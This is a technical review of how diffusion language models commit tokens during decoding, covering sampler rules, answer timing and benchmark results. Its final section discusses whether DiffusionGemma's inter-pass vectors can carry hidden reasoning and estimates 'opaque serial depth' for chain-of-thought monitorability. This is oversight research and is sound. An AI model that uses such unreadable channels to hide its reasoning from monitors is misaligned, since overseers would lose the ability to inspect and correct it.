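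3. Each copied blank can attend to the candidates for other positions but not to those for its own. The original blanks can't attend to any of the added tokens, so their predictions are unaffected.
4. If the original and the copy have the same top prediction, and the original's confidence is at least 0.7, the sampler commits the token.

All of this happens in one forward pass. The results below are for LLaDA.

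| Rule | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 76.5% in 79 passes | 42.1% in 176 passes |
| Threshold 0.7 | 76.0% in 49 passes | 36.0% in 110 passes |
| LEAP, minimum confidence 0.7 | 78.0% in 58 passes | 42.7% in 125 passes |

LEAP used 27% fewer passes on GSM8K and 29% fewer on HumanEval without losing accuracy, so a good part of the waiting under the 0.9 threshold was unnecessary. Simply lowering the threshold to 0.7 reduced the HumanEval score by six points. Some of the predictions committed at 0.7 must have been premature, or safe to commit individually but not together.

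Training the network to be more confident doesn't remove the delay either. On dParallel's retrained LLaDA, LEAP raised tokens per pass on GSM8K from 4.7 to 7.2, while accuracy fell from 75.4% to 75.1%.

*CreditDecoding* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a token's history to shorten the delay before it is committed. In every pass, the current top prediction at a position earns credit, and old credit shrinks by 30%. The sampler then raises the token's probability according to its credit. With the paper's settings, a token whose confidence stays at 0.78 for many passes ends up with an adjusted confidence of 0.90. Over eight benchmarks, the method averaged 5.48 tokens per pass, compared with 4.31 for Fast-dLLM. Accuracy rose slightly on average but fell from 78.5% to 77.2% on GSM8K.

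The same work shows that settling time depends on the sampler as well as the network and the prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues plotted when the eventual token at each position first became the top prediction under three samplers. The plots differed because each sampler had created a different canvas. With CreditDecoding, the eventual tokens became the top predictions earlier. The researchers attribute this partly to the better context that earlier commitments provide.

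The delay also seems to vary by task. In the GSM8K traces, tokens late in the response stayed at low confidence until the sampler had filled earlier positions, then rose sharply. In the HumanEval traces, confidence started rising earlier but more slowly. A slow rise leaves more passes between a token becoming the top prediction and its confidence reaching 0.9, so a late commitment may be weaker evidence of late settling in code than in arithmetic. But these plots follow only a few tokens.

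### How early the final answer appears

In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked when the correct final answer first becomes the top prediction. They ran LLaDA on GSM8K with 256 positions and one commitment per pass, and kept only responses that ended with the right answer. In some runs, they placed the suffix "Answer:" near the end of the canvas in advance.

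| Choice of positions | Correct answer has appeared by 25% of passes | By 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident, blocks of 32, with suffix | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, no blocks | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The 97% figure in the abstract comes from unmasking tokens in random order. With the usual sampler and no suffix, only a quarter of the correct answers had appeared by the halfway point of decoding.

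Even the lower figures don't measure a delay directly, because the halfway point is set by the number of steps needed to fill the whole canvas. When the sampler works in blocks and commits one token per pass, it finishes any response shorter than 128 tokens by that point. The answer in such a response counts as early even if the sampler wrote it as soon as the network predicted it. Random order has a similar problem, since the sampler fills a given position by the halfway point in half of all runs. The remaining 47 points of the 97.2% are still substantial and do reflect answers predicted before commitment.

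The jump from 24.2% to 75.8% with the suffix suggests that the network was often uncertain about the answer's position rather than its value. The suffix fixes where the number goes but contains no information about the arithmetic, and Li and colleagues likewise describe it as removing uncertainty about the output format. This resembles the positional uncertainty seen with return statements in code, and an answer spread over several possible positions wouldn't count as settled at any of them. Random order probably helps in the same way, because it places words and padding across the whole canvas early, which reveals the layout of the response.

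Li and colleagues also record when an answer first matches, even if it changes afterward. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) reports that many questions had a correct answer at some intermediate pass and a wrong one at the end, a pattern it calls temporal oscillation. Li and colleagues exclude all such cases because they keep only responses that end correctly.

For responses with wrong answers, Li and colleagues recorded the last change instead, and most of these changes came in the final fifth of the passes. They conclude that the network's answer keeps changing when it is wrong. That may be true, but they measured the first match for right answers and the last change for wrong ones. The last change can't come before the first match in the same response, so right answers would tend to look settled earlier even if answers in both groups kept changing for equally long. Comparing the last change in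 both groups would show whether wrong answers keep changing for longer.

Prophet uses the early settling of answers to shorten decoding. When the top candidate in the answer region leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin, it stops step-by-step generation and fills every remaining blank at once. It scored 77.9% on GSM8K in about 160 passes, against 77.1% in 256 passes without it. Prophet saved much less time when added to a threshold sampler. Fast-dLLM with its cache was 6.82 times as fast as the baseline, and adding Prophet raised this to 7.66 times, cutting the remaining time by 11%.

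### Stability as a condition for committing

Some samplers require a prediction to be stable before they commit it. *KLASS* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses KL divergence to compare the full prediction at each blank with the one from the previous pass. It commits a token if the token's confidence is above one threshold and the divergence has stayed below another in each of the last two comparisons. On the mathematics and code benchmarks, the confidence threshold ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 and the divergence threshold from 0.001 to 0.01.

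| Rule | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, HumanEval | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per pass | 75.1% in 256 | 39.6% in 256 | 79.6% in 256 | 58.5% in 256 |
| Confidence above 0.9 | 75.2% in 74 | 37.8% in 54 | 73.7% in 75 | 50.0% in 52 |
| Divergence below 0.001 | 74.5% in 156 | 40.2% in 112 | 76.7% in 150 | 59.4% in 74 |
| KLASS | 76.5% in 99 | 40.9% in 92 | 79.4% in 156 | 59.4% in 75 |

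KLASS was more accurate than the confidence threshold in all four cases, but took more passes each time. The gain on Dream depends on the setup. When Zhang and colleagues reran both rules in blocks of 32, KLASS scored higher on GSM8K with LLaDA (78.8% against 76.5%) but lower with Dream (76.1% against 77.6%).

The KLASS rule also adds a delay to the commitment record. Two small divergences in a row mean that three successive predictions were almost the same, so a token that KLASS commits in the ordinary way has usually been settled for at least two passes. Because of this delay, the record is better evidence that a token had settled but slightly worse evidence of when it settled.

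Kim, Hong and colleagues support the rule with a proof that a wrong prediction can't stay perfectly stable while the context improves. Suppose a wrong token currently leads the right one by a margin β in the network's prediction, the right token would lead by γ in a nearly ideal context, and the network's predictions are off by at most δ. The prediction must then move by at least Δ = (β + γ − 2δ)/2 in total variation distance as the context reaches that nearly ideal state. If this takes M passes, the average divergence per pass is at least 2Δ²/M².

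This guarantee is weak in practice. With β = 0.2, γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, Δ is 0.35. Over 50 passes, the average divergence need only be 0.0001, which is a tenth of the strictest threshold KLASS used on the mathematics and code benchmarks. A wrong token could therefore stay below that stability threshold on every pass. The proof also assumes that the context ends up right. If the sampler has already committed a wrong intermediate result, an answer that follows from it can be completely stable and still wrong.

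*Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) derives that the expected change in a prediction between passes is a lower bound on how much information the remaining blanks hold about that token. A prediction that keeps changing therefore depends on text that hasn't been filled in yet. But a stable prediction may also depend on missing text. For example, the prediction for a total can stay the same while the sampler fills in the words around a blank price, then change as soon as the price appears.

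*LESS Is More* (2026) treats the choice of when to commit a token as an optimal stopping problem, in which the sampler must decide using only the predictions so far. Its rule combines confidence, the persistence of the top token and the stability of the distribution. All three are computed from predictions already made, so even this rule can only estimate whether a token has settled.

### What happens within one pass

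Some tokens settle in relation to one another within a single forward pass. He and colleagues give an example in which one pass produced all the digits of 1430 and the calculation 1300 + 130 = 1430. A sampler can commit these tokens as one batch, and the record then shows no order among them.

Any order would have to be found in the network's layers. Each blank attends to the visible text and the other blanks' internal states, so a value that forms at one blank in a middle layer can influence another blank in a later layer of the same pass. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the term "latent tokens" for positions that the network predicts but the sampler doesn't fill, because they contribute to other predictions in this way.

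He and colleagues examined the layers using the 2,000 arithmetic solutions from their entropy experiment, with the answer and some earlier digits hidden. They applied the network's output step to the internal state after each layer in its second half, which gives a provisional prediction per layer. From these they calculated two quantities for every answer token:

- Persistence is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, that have the same top prediction as the last.
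- Confidence drop is the highest probability that the token reaches within that run of layers, minus its final probability.

Dream has 28 layers. If a token becomes the most probable in layer 24 and stays so through layer 28, its persistence is 5. If its probability peaks at 0.95 in layer 26 and falls to 0.62 by layer 28, its confidence drop is 0.33.

The table shows error rates for Dream's predictions with a final confidence between 0.6 and 0.9. He and colleagues sorted the drops into four ranges, from 0.08–0.16 to 0.32–0.40.

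| Agreeing final layers | Error rate, small drop | Error rate, large drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.2% | 46.4% |
| 5 to 8 | 4.6% | 23.7% |
| 9 or more | 1.8% | 6.9% |

A large drop multiplies the error rate by three to five in every row. It adds fewer percentage points to the error rate of persistent predictions mainly because they are rarely wrong to begin with. Persistence mattered most at moderate confidence. At confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, Dream's error rate was 26.5% for tokens with at least two agreeing layers and 4.6% for those with at least ten. Above 0.95, persistence made almost no difference.

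Here an error means disagreement with the true solution, so the result is stronger evidence about correctness than LEAP's comparison with the sampler's own output. But the surrounding text was also correct, and in a real run it may contain mistakes. Reading a middle layer through the final output step is also an approximation, because the network was not trained to make predictions from that layer.

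A test inside the sampler confirmed that persistence alone isn't enough to justify committing a prediction. On HumanEval, LLaDA reached 43.3% accuracy in 44 passes with blocks of 32 tokens and a confidence threshold of 0.9. When He and colleagues also admitted less confident predictions that persisted across layers, accuracy fell to 31.1% and the number of passes fell to 29. Penalizing drops in confidence raised accuracy to 41.5%, but the number of passes rose to 41. Most of the speedup had come from tokens that remained the top prediction while losing probability, and these were often wrong.

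In principle, one could order tokens in the same batch by the layer at which each becomes and remains the top prediction. He et al. use persistence to judge reliability and don't report such an order. The top token is also a coarse measure of what the network has determined. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the network's internal states recovered broad linguistic labels more easily than exact words throughout generation. The network could therefore have determined the kind of word at a position while its top prediction still alternates between two synonyms.

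### When commitment time can stand in for settling time

The commitment pass is an upper limit on the settling time. A token committed after pass 3 settled in one of the first three passes, while one committed after pass 40 could have settled in any of the first 40. Early commitments therefore narrow down the settling time much more than late ones, although a forced commitment may have prevented the prediction from changing later.

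The delay is longest when the sampler commits one token per pass. Even if all predictions on a 256-token canvas were settled from the first pass, committing one token per pass would delay them by 127.5 passes on average, and committing two per pass would delay them by 63.5. Dividing the canvas into blocks doesn't shorten this delay, and random and strict left-to-right orders can produce equally long delays.

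Under a confidence threshold, the delay after a block opens is the time a settled prediction takes to reach the threshold. If this delay were the same for every token, tokens within the block would be committed in the order their predictions settled. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found some regularity of this kind on GSM8K, where the average confidence of the eventual token followed a similar curve toward commitment whether the token took few passes or many. But an average can hide large differences between tokens, and two tokens committed one or two passes apart could easily have settled in the opposite order. Larger gaps within a block are safer to interpret, particularly if the log includes confidences and shows that neither token was a fallback.

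## Whether the tokens committed first decide the rest

A sampler may commit a comma, a bracket or padding early because it is easy to predict. But an early token may also settle what the response will say, as when the sampler writes the final number before the working. The commitment record looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to intervene to tell them apart. They can reveal one token and see how the other predictions change, hold a token back, or write a token themselves and let the network fill in the text around it.

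### How much one token changes the others

The simplest intervention is to commit a single token and compare the model's predictions before and after. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Information-Guided Frontier Decoding* with multimodal diffusion models, which take images as well as text. Committing the word "Starbucks" sharply lowered the entropy of the surrounding blanks, the date "2024" lowered it moderately, and punctuation hardly changed it. In another example, committing "mug" or "is" raised the probability of the correct neighboring words, while committing a full stop had little effect and sometimes lowered it. These are single examples, not averages over many texts.

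*Pivot-SD* (2026) turns the idea into a score for every pass. It takes the blanks that remain after a commitment and calculates how far their entropy has dropped on average:

g = (Σ H before − Σ H after) / number of remaining blanks

Suppose three blanks have entropies of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 nats. If committing a name lowers them to 0.5, 1.2 and 0.7, the score, which is the mean drop in entropy, is 0.70. If committing a comma lowers only the second, to 1.4, the score is 0.03. A confidence-based sampler may still commit the comma first, because it doesn't measure the effect on other blanks. *SetCommit* (2026) uses a related probe that freezes the canvas, reveals one predicted token and measures the change at a blank 1 to 32 positions away.

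Committing a near-certain token can have only a limited effect on the network's other predictions. If the predictions came from one joint distribution, committing a token would lower the entropy of any other blank by no more, on average, than the token's own entropy. A token with a confidence of 0.99 and one alternative has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so it could hardly decide anything that the network wasn't already predicting. Uncertain commitments, including fallbacks, therefore have the most room to change the rest. *Ripple-Pivot Search* (2026) accordingly looks for blanks of middling entropy to fill early, because the choice matters there but the right token is usually still among the leading candidates.

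Real networks don't satisfy the limit exactly. Entropy can also fall without the predictions improving, because a wrong token can lead the network to assign higher probability to wrong tokens at neighboring positions.

Fang and colleagues built a sampler that favors confident tokens with uncertain neighbors and penalizes punctuation. Averaged over three models, the share of image captions that mentioned objects not in the picture fell from 12.3% to 9.7%. Without the term for uncertain neighbors, which was meant to find informative tokens, the share was 10.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that term.

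Easy tokens can also constrain the content by taking up space. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an early full stop sometimes left too little room for the facts a sentence had to contain. Padding with end-of-text tokens can have a larger effect. *Answer First, Reason Later* reports that on GSM8K, LLaDA gave an answer with almost no reasoning in 3.2% of responses when the sampler suppressed these tokens and in 90.8% when it didn't. Accuracy was 75.6% with suppression and 52.8% without it.

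### Answers committed before the reasoning

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues study what happens when the sampler fixes a final answer early. They call a response answer-first if the median pass at which the sampler commits the answer tokens is earlier than the median pass for the reasoning tokens printed before them. Backfill is the share of reasoning positions that the sampler commits after the answer.

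One experiment compared the usual unrestricted sampler with frontier gating, which lets the sampler commit tokens only near the leftmost blank. If the leftmost blank is at position 40, the sampler can choose among the blanks at positions 40 to 55. The network still predicts the whole canvas, and the sampler still commits the same number of tokens per pass.

The main test ran LLaDA on 1,069 GSM8K questions with a canvas of 512 positions. One prompt specified only how to state the final answer, and the other added "Let's think step by step."

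| Prompt | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, frontier gating | Answer-first responses, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 76.9% | 82.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 74.3% | 83.2% | 24.5% |

The step-by-step instruction made answer-first responses more common and increased the benefit of gating by 3.3 percentage points (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1). The estimate was 7.7 points on the first 247 questions, which the researchers had used to develop the analysis.

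Under the format-only prompt, gating corrected 59.5% of the unrestricted sampler's errors in responses where the answer came first, compared with 16.4% of its other errors. Difficulty probably doesn't explain this gap, because answer-first responses were more common on problems with longer solutions, where errors would likely be harder to correct. Their share rose from 4.5% to 41.1% across the groups as solution length increased. But the comparison is observational, so it can't establish that the early answer caused the errors.

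When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the two samplers produced the same tokens in the same order on all 250 questions tested. Those responses contained only seven ordinary tokens, so they fitted inside the gating window.

### Backfill on short canvases

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the LLaDA models often committed the answer while most of the reasoning was still blank. With a canvas of 512, LLaDA-8B typically committed the answer 23% of the way through the passes, and the median reasoning token was committed at 50%. The next table also includes LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with additional preference training. "Gain" is the accuracy with frontier gating minus the accuracy without it, in percentage points.

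| Canvas | LLaDA-8B backfill | Gain | LLaDA-1.5 backfill | Gain | Dream backfill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 | 84% | 13.0 | 2% | 3.2 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 | 80% | 6.9 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 | 6% | 4.9 | 1% | 5.3 |

Backfill wastes space if the reasoning is meant to find the answer. On the 512-position canvas, LLaDA-8B wrote about 113 reasoning tokens before the answer without gating and about 486 with it. Gating may therefore help by making more reasoning available, rather than through the order itself. Consistent with this, gating on a canvas of 256 gave slightly higher accuracy (29.6%) than unrestricted sampling on a canvas of 512 (27.5%).

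Dream had almost no backfill for gating to remove, so its gains need another explanation. At 1,024 positions, 54 of its unrestricted responses filled the entire canvas, and all 54 were wrong. Without such responses, the gains were 1.0 to 2.3 points, and the confidence intervals included zero at every canvas length.

Delaying the answer further doesn't keep improving accuracy. When Yeom and colleagues varied the gating window from 1 to 128 positions on LLaDA-8B, the timing of the answer changed, but the accuracies were statistically indistinguishable. Gating also had no measurable effect on HumanEval or MBPP, where the answer is the whole function and is harder to separate from its derivation.

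### Holding the answer back

To test the timing of the answer directly, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems. They reserved one position for the letter of the answer, after 280 blanks for reasoning, and compared three conditions:

1. The sampler runs without a delay.
2. It can't commit the answer letter until pass 140, about halfway through.
3. It can't commit one particular reasoning token until pass 140. The researchers chose the token whose commitment time without a delay was closest to that of the answer.

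| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer delay minus reasoning delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

All three differences are statistically significant. On Dream, delaying the answer corrected 18.0% of responses and spoiled 3.6%.

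The control is weaker than it looks because the score depends only on the answer letter, which LLaDA-8B normally commits around pass 6 and Dream around pass 2. Once the sampler has written the letter, a delayed reasoning token can't affect the score. The experiment shows that the networks choose a better letter when they have more reasoning to work from, but not that an early letter changes the reasoning written afterward.

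Reserving a position for the answer also makes the answer appear unusually early, within the first 2% of passes for LLaDA-8B and the first 0.7% for Dream, compared with 23% and 42% in their ordinary MATH responses. The size of the effect therefore can't be generalized to free-form text. Yeom and colleagues add that they matched the two tokens on timing but not on influence, so delaying another important token might also have helped.

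A result from He and colleagues suggests that delaying the answer improves accuracy. In one of their examples, the unrestricted sampler commits a total of $1,330 before the supporting calculation, while delaying the answer gives the correct total of $1,430. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 62.3% when the sampler committed the answer region last, and to 72.0% when it also had to commit the operands of each calculation before the result. He and colleagues don't name the model or benchmark behind these figures. The second constraint added more than the first, which makes sense because every intermediate result is the answer to a smaller problem and can also be committed too early.

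Their experiment with hidden digits supports the same idea, with error rates 17.3 to 29.9 points higher when the working was more uncertain. But these figures include only problems that the network solved under some of the 16 patterns of hidden digits and not others. With four hidden digits, this left 40 of the 2,000 problems for LLaDA. Every pattern gave the same outcome on the other problems, so the average difference over all 2,000 was only 0.6 points. With 32 hidden digits it was 11.6 points for LLaDA and 22.6 for Dream, so uncertain working matters most when much of it is missing.

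Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *HiLo-RD*, delayed the ending of ordinary responses that had no reserved answer position. They selected 155 problems that LLaDA got wrong on a canvas of 512 tokens and right on a canvas of 1,024. On the shorter canvas, they resumed decoding from just before the sampler committed its first token near the end, and blocked that region for the first 10% of the remaining passes. LLaDA then solved 43.2% of the problems, compared with 30.3% in a control run that blocked the highest-scoring position in each of the same passes.

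The control matters because LLaDA had failed all of these problems on the short canvas, so almost any change would rescue some of them. The benefit of delaying the ending in particular is the 12.9-point difference. This may be an underestimate, because the highest-scoring position at the start of the control was the token near the end that the sampler was about to commit.

### When waiting makes the answer worse

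Fact checking gives the opposite result. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, asked LLaDA to judge 500 claims against evidence in the prompt. Each response had 64 positions and contained a verdict, "True" or "False", with a short justification. LLaDA committed the verdict within the first few passes, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

Devasier then blocked the verdict until the sampler had filled a given share of the justification:

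| Justification filled before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The network's top prediction for the verdict was often correct at first and then changed as the justification was filled in. The first quarter did no harm, probably because it was mostly JSON brackets and field names.

The difference from arithmetic probably comes from what the prompt contains. A multi-step calculation produces numbers that aren't in the prompt, so waiting for them can help. In this fact-checking task, the prompt already contains the evidence, and a justification of about 48 tokens can add mistakes but no new facts. For example, LLaDA invented a different date for a judge's confirmation and then rejected a true claim about the date. Devasier didn't run a control that delayed another token, so some of the loss could come from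 disturbing the usual order.

In a further experiment, Devasier tested whether the first token decides the rest by writing the wrong verdict into the canvas and having LLaDA fill in the justification. In 56% of cases the justification supported the wrong verdict or failed in some other way, usually through faulty logic and sometimes through invented facts. In the other 44% it contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. A language model sorted the justifications into these categories, so the split is approximate. The early token strongly influenced the text around it, but the evidence in the prompt often outweighed that influence.

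The justification can also affect the verdict. When Devasier supplied these faulty justifications and left only the verdict blank, accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when people had written the justifications. An error in whichever part the sampler fixes first can therefore cause an error in the other.

Li, Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this influence in LLaDA's attention. Immediately after the sampler committed the first token near the end of a response, attention from the unfilled positions to that region rose by 1.9 percentage points. After 32 more passes, the rise was 4.2 points. Some of the later increase is probably due to the additional text in the region by then, and attention alone doesn't show that the ending changed any prediction.

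### Why a second study found the reasoning first

Yu and colleagues asked LLaDA for the answer before the reasoning and found that it still settled the reasoning first on difficult problems. This seems to contradict Yeom and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues use "answer-first" for the printed order, while Yeom and colleagues use it for the order of commitment.

The two studies also varied different things. Yu and colleagues changed the requested format and the difficulty of the problem, and left the sampler free to postpone an answer when the network had little confidence in it. Yeom and colleagues kept the answer at the end of the text and changed where the sampler could commit. Because a free sampler chooses positions by confidence, it can commit an answer late even if it is printed first, or early even if it is printed last.

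Two studies of LLaDA-8B on MATH-500 agree on when the sampler commits the answer but disagree on whether that is early or late. Yu and colleagues report that it had committed the whole answer after an average of 49 to 73 of 256 passes, depending on the difficulty level, or 19% to 29% of the way through. Yeom and colleagues found 23%. The first group calls this late because a strict left-to-right order would have committed the same answer around pass 13, while the second calls it early because most of the reasoning was still blank.

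Yu and colleagues argue that postponing the answer is what protects LLaDA when the prompt asks for the answer first. Their own comparison of samplers, on the arithmetic problems they wrote for the study, supports this only in part:

| Model and order of commitment | Reasoning printed first | Answer printed first | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 points |
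| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 points |
| LLaDA, strict left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, autoregressive | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 points |

In the third row, the sampler commits the answer before the reasoning, yet LLaDA loses far less than Qwen. Choosing the most confident token reduces the loss by only another 5.1 points. Random order does slightly better, although it can't identify difficult tokens and delay them. It commits the average token halfway through, so the model has some reasoning to use when it commits the answer.

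Training also matters. Dream, which started from an autoregressive model, ran with nearly the same settings as LLaDA, but its GSM8K accuracy fell by 46% in relative terms when the answer had to come first.

### Skipped branch points

The timing of connecting words could also matter. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, found that a confidence-based sampler tends to skip words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since" and fill them in later. These are branch points, where the argument could continue in several directions, and the network is very uncertain about them when it generates text left to right. In free order, the sampler has already written some of the text that follows by the time it commits these words. They then have to connect existing text on both sides, so their entropy is much lower.

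Ni and colleagues argue that this reduces the variety of solutions. They sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6 and measured Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Free order often matched or beat left-to-right order for a single response, but it fell behind as k grew. With 1,024 attempts per HumanEval problem, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. Larger blocks, which give the sampler more freedom, also lowered Pass@k.

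The observation about skipped words still holds, but in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) later found a different cause for the loss of variety. The sampler in these tests draws a token at every blank and keeps only the draw with the highest probability, so an unusual token survives only if every other blank draws something at least as improbable. Suppose ten blanks each have a top token with probability 0.6 and several less likely alternatives. The draw at any one blank misses the top token 40% of the time, but all ten draws miss in only about one pass in 10,000.

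Jeon and colleagues reversed these two steps, so that the sampler first picked the position with the most confident prediction and then drew a token there. At a temperature of 1.2, the share of committed tokens other than the top prediction rose from 0.7% to 37.6% on GSM8K with LLaDA. Pass@k rose to about the level of left-to-right order, even though the new sampler also postpones uncertain positions. Delaying the branch points therefore can't have been the main reason for the lost variety. The two procedures differ only when the sampler draws tokens at random, not when it chooses greedily.

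They also tested what a single early token can do. In the first pass, their sampler filled the blank with the highest entropy instead of the lowest, then continued as before. Responses to the same prompt then varied more in their order of commitment. On HumanEval, the average distance between two responses rose from 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 means identical orders. The sampler also found more correct solutions over 64 attempts than left-to-right order did. It drew the first token at a higher temperature, but the same change helped left-to-right generation much less.

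This is direct evidence that one early commitment can redirect a response. But the researchers chose a position where the network was very uncertain, and a confidence-based sampler normally leaves such positions for later.

### What a reader can conclude from an early answer

A commitment record shows which tokens were in the network's input when it predicted each later token. Suppose LLaDA commits "48" after pass 20 and "12 × 4 =" after pass 60. The answer was then in the input when the network made its final prediction of the working, and the network can't have computed the answer from the finished working. The printed response doesn't show this order, because the working appears before the answer.

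Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the record doesn't show when the network computed 48. They also warn against treating an early answer as a guess, because every pass processes the full question and everything on the canvas.

Yu and colleagues' easiest problems ask for the sum of three numbers hidden in a long text. When the response had to give the sum first and then list the three numbers, LLaDA committed the sum after about 10 passes and was right 99% of the time. Its predictions for the list didn't become reliable until pass 87, so it had evidently found and added the numbers before it could reliably predict the text that reports them.

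Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, measured how much of the reasoning was still blank when an answer settled. They tested LaViDa, a multimodal model that Fang and colleagues also tested, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about images. The sampler filled a canvas of 128 positions in 64 passes, without blocks. On V\*Bench, a test of finding small details in images, the answer letter settled around pass 6, and the sampler committed it around pass 24. When the letter settled, 89.4% of the positions before it were still blank. On the other two sets, the figures were 98.1% and 96.2%.

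The answer letter settled early whether or not it was correct. On the two datasets where Kim and Choi separated right from wrong answers, more than 95% of the reasoning was still blank in both groups when the letter settled. Letters also settle more easily than numbers because there are only a few options, so an arbitrary first choice will sometimes match the final one.

They then reran V\*Bench in blocks of 8 positions. The sampler now committed the answer around pass 56, and only 1.7% of the preceding text was blank when the answer settled. Part of this shift comes from the measurement, because the log contains no prediction for the answer until its block opens. By the commitment record, LaViDa now answered after writing nearly all of its reasoning, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 41.9% to 39.8%. Among responses with a readable answer, it rose from 41.9% to 43.4%, so the written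 reasoning made little difference to which letter the model chose.

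## What can be recorded besides the commitment order

Kim and Choi could see that LaViDa's answers settled early only because they logged predictions for blanks that the sampler hadn't filled yet. The most detailed study of such predictions so far concerns DiffusionGemma. Engels and colleagues asked two questions about it:

- Variable transparency: can people read the model's intermediate states?
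- Algorithmic transparency: can people use those states to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output?

Reading the states between passes is easy for LLaDA and Dream if they run without a cache, because the finished text and its commitment record are enough to rebuild every canvas. They are not enough for DiffusionGemma, because the record leaves out the vector that each position carries over to the next pass.

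### The token bottleneck

Each vector is a weighted average of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. If "card" has a probability of 0.6 at a position and "house" has 0.4, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "card" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "house". The next pass adds a transformed version of this vector to the embedding of the token on the canvas. The network can therefore receive information about both candidates while the canvas shows only one of them, or a random token.

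Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry information beyond a few readable candidate tokens. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the leading tokens and spread the remainder evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erased any differences among the unlikely tokens. On coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, the altered model performed as well as the original when they kept the top eight tokens, or every token with a probability of at least 0.03. The altered vectors still aren't plain text, because each remaining token keeps its exact probability, and those probabilities could carry information.

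The result is reassuring only if a reader can make sense of the remaining tokens. On 800 user prompts with the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% of them matched or resembled a token within ten positions in the finished text, even in the first passes. This test is fairly generous because it counted a token as similar if it was among the 50 nearest neighbors of a final token. With 21 positions to compare, about 1,070 tokens could qualify. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, but common words such as "the" will often qualify by chance. With the top-eight rule, many more tokens fitted no category. Late in generation, one token often has nearly all the probability and the other seven are arbitrary, though Engels and colleagues can't rule out that those seven convey hidden reasoning.

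A follow-up study, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, found that performance stayed high with only the top token if the sampler was more cautious. With the standard sampler, severe truncation often made the model repeat one token endlessly. Doubling the maximum number of passes to 96, raising the temperatures and cutting the entropy budget from 0.1 to 0.02 largely prevented these loops. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from the sampler, not from missing information.

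The same study also found rare cases in which lower-ranked tokens matter. When asked for a word-level palindrome, DiffusionGemma first settled on "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". Meanwhile, "All for one and one for all" gained probability in the vectors, and after a few passes it replaced the first sentence on the canvas. Removing the second sentence's tokens from the vectors prevented the switch. A commitment record would show at most that some positions had reopened, not that a second sentence had been gaining probability there.

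### What a serial depth of 1.1 means

Engels and colleagues also estimated how much sequential work DiffusionGemma can do without producing anything readable. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation between two readable points. They break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three, because four additions can run at once, then two, then one. The published figures are upper bounds, since finding the shallowest possible version of a large network is impractical.

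| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between passes are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The figure of 1.1 means that one DiffusionGemma pass allows about as much hidden sequential computation as Gemma 4 performs for one token. It depends on people being able to read what DiffusionGemma carries from pass to pass, and the token experiment is the evidence that they can. The figure of 28.6 is for the maximum of 48 passes. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third of that figure, which would still be nearly ten times Gemma 4's.

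Both bounds are probably too high, because the software that calculates them counts the sorting of tokens among the models' expert subnetworks, which adds no real depth. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without such experts, has a bound of only 13,750. The true ratio could therefore differ from 1.1.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) don't accept that the vectors are readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, they count a state as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meanings come from pretraining on material that people can understand. LLaDA and Dream meet this standard, but DiffusionGemma does not. Sheffield and colleagues think it is worth trying to interpret the vectors, but expect such methods to work less well on larger models. They also want a measure that developers can apply before training a model, which rules out an experiment on the finished network.

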